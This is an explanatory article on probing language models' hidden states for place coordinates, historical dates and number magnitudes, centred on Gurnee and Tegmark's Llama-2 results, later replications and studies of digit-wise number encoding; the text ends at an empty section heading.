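# Probing Language Models for Space, Time and Numerical Quantities

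## What does it mean to read a place, a date or a number from a language model?

Probing is a way to find out what information the internal state of a neural network carries. A researcher runs text through the network, records the numbers the network computes along the way, and fits a small separate function, the probe, to predict some property of the text from those numbers. The network stays unchanged. Early probing studies looked for linguistic properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Later studies looked for properties of the things a text is about, such as the latitude of a city, the year of a person's death or the size of a number. These are all world variables, meaning continuous quantities in the world that a text refers to.

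A probe reads a latitude from the numbers inside a language model while the model processes a place name. This differs from asking a chatbot "What is the latitude of Tenerife?" because the model doesn't have to produce an answer.

### From a name to a hidden state

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list. A model might split the name "Canary Islands" into two tokens, "Canary" and "Islands", and many names split into more. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that 97% of names in a large set of places and historical figures span several tokens in the open model family Pythia, with a median of three.

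The model looks up each token's starting vector in a table. The smallest version of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters, and each of its starting vectors is a list of 4,096 numbers. The starting vector for "Islands" is the same in "Canary Islands" as in "Falkland Islands", so a probe that reads only the last token at this stage cannot distinguish the two archipelagos.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what is already there:

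h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state of one token after layer ℓ. Since every layer only adds, the hidden state after layer 20 equals the starting vector plus the outputs of forty parts. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains that they use this name because every part of every layer takes its input from the total and adds its output to it. After the last layer, a final linear step turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

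Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "Canary" contains nothing from "Islands". Most probes for places and dates read the hidden state at the last token of a name, which is the first position where the whole name is available. There is some reason to expect that state to contain geographic information, because the words likely to follow "Canary Islands" (Spain, Tenerife, volcano, flights) depend on which islands these are. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often retrieve facts.

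### From hidden states to a linear probe

Probing starts with a list of names with known answers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took their world places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and dropped those whose articles few people had viewed. Small choices in preparing the list can spoil a result. About a quarter of the place names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County", because otherwise the probe would have read the hidden state of the word "Iowa".

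The researcher runs every name through the model and saves the last token's hidden state at one layer. These states form a table A, with one row per name and one column per dimension. For the world places and the smallest Llama-2, A has 39,585 rows and 4,096 columns. A second table Y holds the labels, with the latitude and longitude in degrees, 28 and −16, in the row for the Canary Islands. The researcher sets some rows aside as a test set and fits the probe on the rest, usually repeating the procedure for each layer.

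A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting it means choosing the weights, and the usual method for continuous labels is ridge regression:

Ŵ = argmin over W of ( ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² ) = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

W is the table of weights, with one column for latitude and one for longitude, and Ŵ is the fitted version. AW is the table of predictions. The first term, ‖Y − AW‖², adds up the squared errors on the training names, and the second adds up the squared weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Aᵀ is A with rows and columns exchanged, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any given λ above zero, there is exactly one solution, which a computer can calculate directly. Most probes also include a constant, so that the predictions need not centre on zero.

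With λ at zero, this is ordinary least squares, which is unreliable with thousands of dimensions. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives two textbook cases where the columns of A cause trouble. They may be strongly correlated, or they may outnumber the rows. In the second case the fit is meaningless, because with 4,000 names and 4,096 columns, some set of weights will almost always reproduce every training label exactly, even if the labels were shuffled at random. Large datasets avoid this second problem, but their columns are still strongly correlated. The fit can then give nearly identical columns huge positive and negative weights whose effects cancel on the training names but not on other names.

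The penalty is useful because it shrinks some weights more than others. Along each main direction in which the hidden states vary, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by s²/(s² + λ), where s² measures how much the hidden states vary along that direction. With λ = 10, a direction with s² = 1,000 keeps 99% of its weight, while a direction with s² = 1 keeps 9%. The probe therefore relies mostly on large differences between names and largely ignores small ones, where noise is most likely to be mistaken for signal. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, without using the test names. They leave out one training name at a time, predict its value from the others, and keep the λ with the smallest errors.

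### Scoring the predictions

The standard score is R², the share of the labels' variance that the predictions account for. Suppose that four people in the test set died in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1800, and that the probe predicts 1550, 1600, 1700 and 1750. The errors are 50, 0, 0 and 50 years, and their squares add up to 5,000. Someone who knew only the average, 1650, would be off by 150, 50, 50 and 150 years, and those squares add up to 50,000. So

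R² = 1 − 5,000 / 50,000 = 0.9

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than guessing the average scores 0. Negative scores are fairly common in hard tests. If the probe had predicted 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2000 for the same four people, every error would be 200 years, the squares would add up to 160,000, and R² would be −2.2, even though the predictions put the four people in the correct order. For this reason many studies also report a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions.

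R² also depends on how widely the test labels are spread. A probe with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 30 years scores above 0.99 on people whose deaths are spread evenly over 3,000 years, but about −0.08 on people whose deaths are spread evenly over a single century.

### What changes when the label is a quantity

Researchers developed most probing methods for labels with a few possible values, such as noun or verb. Probing for a quantity raises additional difficulties.

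The choice of units can affect how well a probe's error reflects its accuracy. Measuring time in months instead of years doesn't change R², because the probe's weights and predictions scale with the target. Degrees are more of a problem because a degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator but half that at 60° north. Minimising squared error in degrees therefore gives a one-degree east-west error the same weight in Oslo as in Nairobi, though it is half as far on the ground. Kilometres can also mislead, since, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out, an error of 500 km matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

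The choice of scale matters most for magnitudes. If the labels run from 1 to 1,000,000, squared error on the raw numbers depends almost entirely on the largest ones, and a probe can score well while confusing 10 with 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is as large as the step from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The two scales test for different structure in the hidden states, since a linear probe that fits the logarithm well will usually fit the raw number badly.

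Some quantities wrap around. Fiji lies on both sides of the 180° meridian, so two places there can have longitudes of 179 and −179, which differ by 358 even though the places are roughly 210 km apart. Weekdays have the same problem if Monday is 1 and Sunday is 7. One remedy is to have the probe predict the sine and cosine of an angle, which give a point on a circle, instead of a single number.

The most far-reaching difficulty is that neighbouring items resemble each other. A random split will put one Spanish town in the training set and the next one in the test set, and a probe that only identifies the country as Spain will place the second town fairly well. Barenholtz calculates that 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% of the variance in longitude in the world dataset lies between countries, so a probe can account for most of the variance by identifying the country alone. A block holdout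 addresses this by leaving out a whole country, continent or period when fitting the probe and testing on what was left out.

### Co-occurrence and static word vectors

Neighbouring places also appear near similar words in text, which offers a rival explanation for much of what probes find. Co-occurrence is how often two words appear near each other. "Tenerife" and "Lanzarote" both appear near "Spanish", "volcanic", "beach" and "euro", while "Oslo" appears near "Norwegian", "fjord" and "krone". Dates work in a similar way, since people from the same century are mentioned alongside the same wars, titles and trades. These patterns can track location and date even if no sentence states a coordinate or a year.

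A static word vector compresses such patterns into one fixed list of numbers per word, often 300 of them. The best-known collections are GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. They are learned from a large body of text, and words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. Some relations between words can then be expressed as arithmetic. The newsletter post *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* gives the classic example, in which the vector for Paris, minus France, plus Italy, should be close to Rome. For a name of several words, researchers average the vectors, which loses the word order. Each word also has the same vector in every context, so "sharp" is represented identically in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Static entity vectors remove part of this ambiguity by giving one vector to each identified person or place, learned from the words and links around its mentions. Neither kind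 uses a network to process the name in context, so a probe on static vectors measures how well word associations alone can predict a place, a date or a number.

A probe can fit more with 4,096 numbers than with 300, so a fair comparison of the two requires shortening the longer vectors, which can be done with principal components. The first component is the direction along which the hidden states of all the names vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping the first 300 components reduces each name from 4,096 numbers to 300 and preserves as much variance as any 300 directions can. However, the directions with the most variance are not necessarily the relevant ones. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the first several components of their hidden states separated types of entity, and latitude may well be in later components.

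### Decodable, represented, used

If a probe predicts the latitudes of places left out of its training with a high R², this shows only that latitude can be decoded from the hidden states. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) illustrates this limit with an example that neuroscientists call decoding from the retina. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from the signals in the retina, but this wouldn't mean that the retina recognises objects, because the decoder would be doing the recognising. Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute by itself, but it can still compute something. Gurnee and Tegmark describe such a case. If the hidden states contained only a separate direction for each country, a linear probe could put every place at the centre of its country by giving the direction for Spain a weight of 40, the one for Norway a weight of 62, and so on. The resulting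 map would look reasonable, but its geometry would come entirely from the labels used to train the probe.

Whether the model uses the quantity is a causal question. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the model uses the quantity, a researcher has to intervene, for example by shifting the hidden state along a latitude probe's direction and checking whether the model's answers move north or south accordingly. Information that the model encodes can also fail to reach its answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) treats encoding the information and carrying it into the answer as two stages that can fail independently.

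Of the three terms, "represents" has the least settled meaning. In machine learning it often means little more than "decodable", or covers any internal state between input and output. Yetman (2025) sets a stricter standard in *Representation in large language models*, where an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets all four conditions for someone who navigates by it. The map also carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does concerns ink. A probe's score bears only on the first condition. On this account, showing representation also requires evidence of use, whereas many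 probing papers claim representation as soon as a linear probe succeeds.

The country example shows why the three claims need separate evidence. A model might store only that Seville is in Spain and use that fact to pick a language, a currency or a football league. A probe could then decode latitude from the model's hidden states, and intervening on those states would change its answers, even though the model would not represent latitude.

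## How accurately can places and dates be read from hidden states?

The present debate goes back to a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark, two researchers at MIT, fitted linear probes to Llama-2. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) describes earlier work from 2021, in which Liétard and colleagues probed smaller models, relatives of the early language model BERT, using 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. Liétard and colleagues called the geographic information in those models limited. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected that the models were too small, since the largest had 345 million parameters and the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion. They also used far more names and added dates.

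### Six lists of names

Three of their lists contain places labelled with coordinates: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the contiguous United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three contain items with dates: 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 28,389 New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020. Most of the lists mix several types of item. For example, the world list has cities, lakes and cathedrals, so a probe that works only for cities would score badly on it.

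The United States has 31 counties called Washington, so to avoid ambiguity Gurnee and Tegmark deleted duplicate city and county names unless one place had at least twice the population of the next. They also put the creator's name before the titles of songs and books, many of which are generic, as in "Stephen King's It". A probe could then use Queen songs in the training set to date one in the test set, so they kept all the works of one creator in the same set. They did the same with New York buildings that belong to one complex. To get headlines about events that have a date, they kept only those from five news desks and the first ten pages of the newspaper, and dropped any with a question mark.

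The world list comes from English Wikipedia and still leans towards English-speaking countries. Gurnee and Tegmark also noticed that it contains many more railway stations in the United Kingdom than in any other country. A probe could lower its error by placing any name that ends in "railway station" closer to Britain.

### The scores

The table gives R² on test names for probes on the last token's hidden state, taken 60% of the way through the layers, in the three sizes of Llama-2. The last column is for a nonlinear probe.

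| Dataset | 7B, linear | 13B, linear | 70B, linear | 70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

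Barenholtz closely reproduced the published results for the smallest model, Llama-2-7B. He extracted its hidden states again, using the same names and the same split, and obtained 0.87 for world coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, compared with the published 0.88 and 0.79.

Barenholtz also reports errors in kilometres and years, which make the scores easier to judge. On 5,984 test places, half of the Llama-2-7B predictions fall within 758 km of the true location. That is enough to tell Spain from Norway but not London from Edinburgh, which are about 530 km apart. For the historical figures, the median error is 95 years over a range of nearly 2,800 years. So an R² near 0.9 for places or near 0.8 for dates can still come with typical errors of hundreds of kilometres or nearly a century.

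R² is a poor basis for ranking the six datasets because their labels differ so much in spread. If the release dates were spread evenly over their 70 years, an R² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about seven years. The same calculation for the headlines, with an R² of only 0.746, gives about a year and a half. Headlines also give more evidence of their dates than bare names do. One headline in the dataset is "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj", which a reader could date to the pandemic from its wording. The only comparable hint in "Blanche of Castile" is perhaps the medieval form of the name.

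New York City has by far the lowest scores. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected this, because few people write about places like the Borden Avenue Bridge. New York City also shows the largest relative gain from model size, with the largest model's R² about 1.6 times that of the smallest. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed spatial models of individual cities.

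### Size and depth

The largest model has the highest linear score on all six datasets. The gain is small for world places, where unexplained variance falls from 12% to 9%, and large for headlines, where it falls from 44% to 25%. This may be because larger models mainly retain more about obscure things, and the world list leaves out places that few people look up.

The benefit of model size for world places depends on the measure, though. Gurnee and Tegmark report a proximity error, which is the fraction of all predictions that lie closer to a place's true location than the prediction for that place does. Random guessing gives 0.5. When they average this error by country, so that every country counts equally, the smallest model and the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, both score 0.071. For New York, however, the error averaged over boroughs falls from 0.331 with the smallest model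 to 0.262 with the largest.

In all three models, accuracy, measured by R², rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Gurnee and Tegmark connect this with research on how language models recall facts, which locates much of the recall in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, typically at the last token of the subject's name. On this reading, the early layers combine the tokens of the name and add what the model has stored about the subject, and the later layers carry that information forward.

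The curve starts well above zero. Gurnee and Tegmark began at layer 1, after the first round of attention. Barenholtz added layer 0, the starting vector of the last token alone, and found that a probe on it already reaches an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. The last token of a place name can be informative because endings such as "shire" and "ville" are more common in some places than others. The layers raise R² to 0.88 for both coordinates at the best layer. The increase is larger for year of death, from 0.31 to 0.78, which makes sense if the last token of a surname reveals little about the century.

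### Would a nonlinear probe find more?

A linear probe can miss information that the hidden states hold in a more complicated form. To find out how much, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units:

prediction = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For the smallest model, W₁ alone has about a million weights, compared with 8,192 for a linear probe that predicts two coordinates.

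Using a nonlinear probe instead of a linear one improves accuracy very little. Across three models and six datasets, the largest gain in R² is 0.020, and the nonlinear probe does worse in nine of the eighteen comparisons. The largest drop is for headlines in the smallest model, from 0.564 to 0.467. The nonlinear probe can approximate any linear one, so where it scores lower, it most likely fitted noise in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark take the result as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, but the experiment supports only the more cautious wording they add, "or at the very least are linearly decodable".

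Nonlinear probes have more of an advantage in other set-ups. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports that a linear probe recovers coordinates from models trained on local descriptions of places, but a nonlinear probe does so more accurately. A linear probe that predicts the distance between two places from both of their hidden states reaches an R² of only 0.20. This low score isn't evidence against linear coordinates, because distance is the square root of a sum of squared differences, which no weighted sum can compute, even from perfect coordinates.

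### What comes before the name

In the main experiment, Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model each name on its own. They then tried putting text before the name. Some of this text asked for the fact directly, as in "What is the latitude and longitude of" followed by the place, and some gave a hint, such as that the place is in New York City. Neither kind changed accuracy much. They explain this by saying that training rewards hidden states that already contain the relevant facts for any continuation, whether or not the text includes a question.

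Putting ten random tokens in front of each name, drawn afresh each time, had a much larger effect, lowering R² by an amount that surprised Gurnee and Tegmark. Writing the names in capitals lowered it less. That drop is easier to explain, because a capitalised name breaks into different and rarer tokens, which the early layers have to combine. The score rose notably when Gurnee and Tegmark added a full stop to each headline and probed the hidden state there, which suggests that this state contains a summary of the sentence.

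They describe the results overall as fairly robust to prompting, which is true for sensible prompts but less so for random tokens. A name's position on the probe's map depends partly on the text before it, so the scores in the table, which are for names in isolation, may not carry over to names in the middle of a messy document.

### How much of the map comes from the probe?

A linear probe on the largest model has 8,192 weights for each label, enough to memorise a good deal. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore repeated the experiment with probes fitted to only the first k principal components of the hidden states, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. For each k they recorded R² and the rank correlation.

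The rank correlation rose much faster than R² as the number of components increased. To see how the two can differ, suppose that five people died in 1000 BC, AD 1000, 1800, 1900 and 2000 respectively, and that one component places them at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is perfect, so the rank correlation is 1. But the best straight line through these points has an R² of only 0.75, because the component puts the same distance between 1800 and 2000 as between 1000 BC and 1800. A probe that uses more components can correct the spacing.

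The first few principal components of the hidden states already put the names in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that place and date account for a substantial part of the differences between hidden states, and they take this as further evidence that the model represents both explicitly. They argue that the remaining components translate the model's own coordinates into degrees and years. They conjecture that these coordinates form a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail, with each place expressed as a mixture of the nearest points.

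The first inference is weaker than it looks, because components that separate Latin America from Europe, or antiquity from the twentieth century, would also account for much of the variance and put names in roughly the right order, without any continuous coordinate. The experiment does show that the probe's success doesn't depend on thousands of obscure directions. Barenholtz reaches the same conclusion, finding that keeping only 300 components lowers R² for Llama-2-7B from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for year of death.

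### An axis from a few examples

A more drastic way to limit the probe's contribution is to give it almost no labels. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with as few as two pairs of examples. The method uses the single vector that an embedding model returns for a whole text, rather than hidden states. It therefore works on models whose internals are secret, such as the embedding models that companies like OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI sell access to.

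The researcher picks K pairs of seed texts from opposite ends of a scale, for instance three late speeches p₁, p₂, p₃ and three early ones q₁, q₂, q₃. The axis is the sum of the differences between their vectors, and the score of any other text c is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis:

d = (p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (p_K − q_K)

score(c) = cos(c, d) = (Σ c·pᵢ − Σ c·qᵢ) / ‖d‖

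The second form, which holds when c has length 1, shows that the score measures how much more c resembles the late seeds than the early ones. The procedure outputs a ranking and does not fit a date to any text. Feuerstein and colleagues compare this ranking with the true order using Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order, and random guessing gives a τ of 0.

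In their first test, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three seed pairs, Voyage's model voyage-lite-01 reached a τ of 0.79 and OpenAI's ada-002 reached 0.59. A single seed pair gave unstable scores. Early and late seeds should differ only in time, but the president's party can also change between them, so the researchers also ranked each party's speeches separately. The OpenAI model improved to 0.72 for Republican and 0.80 for Democratic presidents. The Voyage model rose to 0.87 for Republicans but fell to 0.71 for Democrats. Differences of this size don't mean much, because there are so few speeches and six of them define the axis.

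The second test is more informative. Feuerstein and colleagues averaged the vectors of each day's articles in the world section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025, then compared three ways of choosing seeds. The first uses the earliest and latest days. The second picks days at random and sorts them by date before dividing them into "early" and "late" groups. The third, a control, assigns random days to the two groups regardless of date, which should produce a τ near zero if the method is sound. The sorted random seeds did far better than the control and, with enough seeds, better than the earliest and latest days, so the ordering doesn't depend on something peculiar to the start and end of the period.

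But the axis only orders days that lie between its seeds. It doesn't place later days after them or earlier days before them in any regular way. Seeds close to the days being ordered also work better than seeds from the whole period. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects drift in news topics instead of a general dimension of time. This seems right, since world news was full of the pandemic in 2020 and the war in Ukraine in 2022. They report that a temporal signal remains after they mask years, events and personal names, but call this result preliminary.

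The test for places used only the names of famous sites, with two seed pairs and Google's text-embedding-004. The correlation between score and true position was 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The squared correlations, 0.63 and 0.89, are the shares of variance that the scores would explain after the best possible rescaling. The longitude figure is close to the R² of Gurnee and Tegmark's full probe, although the sites here are much better known. The scores placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are ordinary words.

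In a further test, the scores also ordered cities correctly from Tokyo eastwards across the 180° meridian to Manhattan, with a τ of 0.85. Feuerstein and colleagues take this as a hint that the model represents longitude as a loop. However, the texts in this test named the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", and the scores could produce the same order without any loop if they reflected how much more each text resembled one end of the route than the other.

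A probe might produce a map by learning a separate latitude for each country's direction. The seed axis is built from only four places, too few to supply latitudes for dozens of countries, so the order of the other places must come from the vectors. The method can't show whether that order reflects location or only similarity in how people write about the places.

### Do newer models give the same results?

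The main results still come from Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. Barenholtz's 2026 rerun used the smallest Llama-2 and Pythia-2.8B, also from 2023. Pythia scored lower, at 0.74 for coordinates and 0.70 for year of death. Researchers have tested later models, but each test is smaller or measures something different.

The widest study, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), probed 17 models from five families, including Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-2, with between 0.6 and 72 billion parameters. In all of them, a ridge probe predicted the latitude and longitude of cities it had not seen, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68, while shuffled labels gave values near zero. The study used only 45 cities, which leaves 36 for training in each round, far too few to fit a precise map in a space of a thousand or more dimensions. The results therefore show that the information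 is present across families, but not how accurate it is or that newer models are worse than Llama-2. Larger models did no better. The smallest Qwen3 scores 0.53 and 0.67 on the two coordinates, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores 0.58 and 0.45. A larger model would have little to add if all the models have seen plenty of text about these cities.

The closest repetition of the original experiment is a forum post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, which uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gurnee and Tegmark's own world list. Besides latitude and longitude, its author had a linear probe predict positions on a three-dimensional globe:

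x = cos(latitude) · cos(longitude), y = cos(latitude) · sin(longitude), z = sin(latitude)

On test places, the predicted points were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. This average somewhat understates the error, because the author first removed about 7,000 places for which the model had named the wrong country. Linear probes recovered both a recognisable map and a recognisable globe from the same hidden states, although the globe coordinates are not a linear function of latitude and longitude. The success of a linear probe therefore doesn't show which coordinate system the model uses, or whether it uses one at all.

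In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on the hope that larger models would come to contain detailed maps of cities. They gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B locations in Los Angeles or London and compared each model's description of a location with the text of an Airbnb listing there. Without further training, the first two models scored below a listing picked at random from the training data, and Gemma scored only slightly above it. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models contain limited knowledge of the two cities. The comparison is harsh, since even a random listing is written in the style of a listing. The test also goes from coordinates to text, so it doesn't show what a probe could read from the name of a street or a bridge.

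The gap is wider for dates. *The Other Mind* (2025) describes linear probes on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, and *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear readout of years between 1990 and 2024 in five languages. In both cases, the year appears in the text. Reading "1994" from the hidden state of a written date is a different task from reading 1321 from the hidden state of "Dante Alighieri", because only the second requires the model to have stored something about when Dante lived.

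## How do language models represent the size of a number?

Unlike a person's name, a numeral such as "1321" has a value that can be read from its digits and their order, so it is unsurprising that probes can recover some information about its size. Researchers disagree mainly about how models encode this information.

### How numerals reach the model

Models divide numerals into tokens in different ways. Llama-2 and Mistral-7B use one token per digit, so "1321" becomes four tokens. Llama 3 has a token for every integer from 0 to 999 and splits longer numerals into chunks of up to three digits, so "1321" becomes "132" and "1". BERT splits numerals into word pieces, and the split can differ between two neighbouring numbers. Number words such as "seventy-five" are tokenized like other words, often into several tokens.

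Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained probes on 80% of the integers in a range and tested them on the rest. Probes on GloVe and Word2Vec vectors recovered values accurately up to 1,000, although both models treat each numeral as an indivisible unit. ELMo, which reads words character by character, was the most accurate pre-trained model. BERT did poorly on large ranges. A probe on its vectors picked the largest of five numbers below 10,000 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A character-level network with random weights did surprisingly well, so a probe can recover much of a number's value from its spelling alone.

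Tokenization also determines where a probe can read a number's value. When each digit is its own token, a probe can read the full value at the last digit only after attention has brought in the earlier ones. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, traced this process in Llama-2-7B. After the first layer, their probe predicted nearly the same value for all numbers of the same length, but by layer 10 its predictions were close to the true values. They also found that the hidden state at each digit encodes the value so far, such as 123 at the "3" of "12345678", which makes sense because the model has no information yet about how many digits will follow.

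In Llama 3, a probe can read numbers up to 999 from the model's embedding table. Each number has only one vector there, so the probe is always tested on numbers it did not see in training. The token for 399 does not indicate that the number begins with a 3. Finding separate digits in Llama 3 is therefore stronger evidence that the model has learned them than finding them in Mistral, where each digit is its own token.

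### What the rival accounts predict

The simplest account is that one direction in the hidden state encodes a number's value, with equal steps between consecutive numbers. Another is that this direction encodes the logarithm of the value, so that equal steps correspond to equal ratios between numbers. On the digit-wise account, the model encodes each digit separately instead of encoding the whole value along a single direction.

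The accounts differ in which numbers a model should confuse:

| Pair | Difference in value | Difference in log10 | Digits that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 and 400 | 1 | 0.001 | 3 |
| 399 and 499 | 100 | 0.097 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.097 | 1 |

If the hidden state encodes the value itself with a little noise, a model should often mistake 399 for 400 and almost never for 499. If it encodes the logarithm of the value, 400 is still the more likely mistake, but 399 and 499 should be about as easy to confuse as 4 and 5. If it encodes each digit separately, the model has to get only one digit wrong to mistake 399 for 499, but all three to mistake it for 400.

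### How the scale of the labels affects the result

Researchers can also use probes to compare the accounts, but which account the results seem to favor can depend on the scale of the labels. If a probe's predictions are always 10% too high, its raw error is 1 at 10 and 100,000 at 1,000,000, so it looks accurate for small numbers and inaccurate for large ones. Its log10 error is 0.041 at every value. If the predictions are instead always 50 too high, the raw error is constant, but the log10 error falls from 0.78 at 10 to 0.00002 at 1,000,000.

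The label scale in the study by Zhu and colleagues has caused confusion. They gave two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, and fitted ridge probes to the hidden states. Because the raw values vary widely, they used log2(x) as the label in all experiments. The word "linearly" in their title therefore means that a linear probe can read the logarithm. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, describes the study as favouring linear over logarithmic targets and sets out to reconcile it with work that found logarithmic spacing, but the findings already largely agree on this point.

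The probes reached very high R² in every layer, but a high R² is easy to reach when the target is the logarithm of the number. If the numbers of each length were spread evenly over their range, a probe that used only the digit count would score about 0.99 on this dataset. Even an R² of 0.999 would leave a typical error of about 21%. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of predictions within 1% of the true number, which was below half in every layer. As a control, they had probes predict random numbers with the same digit counts as the real ones. Those probes did worse, so the hidden states carry information about size beyond the digit count. Nonlinear probes had no clear advantage over linear ones.

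### Evidence for separate digits

When Llama 3 8B adds numbers, its mistakes look more like wrong digits than small errors in magnitude. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had it solve 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For example, when the correct total is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one incorrect digit.

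Addition alone can't settle the question, because anyone who adds column by column and forgets a carry makes the same kind of error. Levy and Geva's second task avoids this problem by asking the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs that differ in only one digit. If the model compared values, 121 and 122 should be harder to tell apart than 121 and 171, and errors should be rarest for pairs that differ in the hundreds. Instead, the error rate was 6% for the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds.

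Their probes support the same conclusion. For each digit t, a linear probe predicts the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), which places the ten digits around a circle. The researchers trained these probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 and 92% in Mistral. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle identified fewer than 1% exactly.

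That last comparison is uneven, because a digit's predicted angle can be off by 18 degrees before it rounds to the wrong digit, but with 2,000 positions the margin is 0.09 degrees. A hidden state could encode the value to within a few per cent and still fail the second test. The other bases are a better comparison, since digits in base 9 or 11 allow about the same margin as in base 10. Accuracy in bases other than 10 was still typically no higher than 20%.

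Levy and Geva then changed the digit codes inside Llama 3 while it processed problems such as "375 + 0 =". For example, rotating the code for the tens digit by half a circle should change 375 to 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. Pushing the hidden state along a linear value direction towards a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit codes therefore affect the answer, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also encode the same number in other ways, since exact hits were rare.

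Zhu and colleagues found similar evidence in Mistral-7B, which represents each digit as a separate token. While the model was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the hidden state at the "8" with the hidden state from the last digit of 9999. A probe would decode 9999 from the new state, so if the model used that value, the sum should have become 11,233. The model answered 6,913, as if only the last digit had changed from 8 to 9.

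A rough representation of magnitude can also affect a model's answer. In another experiment, the researchers shifted Mistral's hidden states along the direction that predicts the logarithm of the answer. The model then gave a larger answer in 73% of cases, counting increases of any size. In one example, the sum rose from 6,455 to 12,515.

### How precise are the starting vectors?

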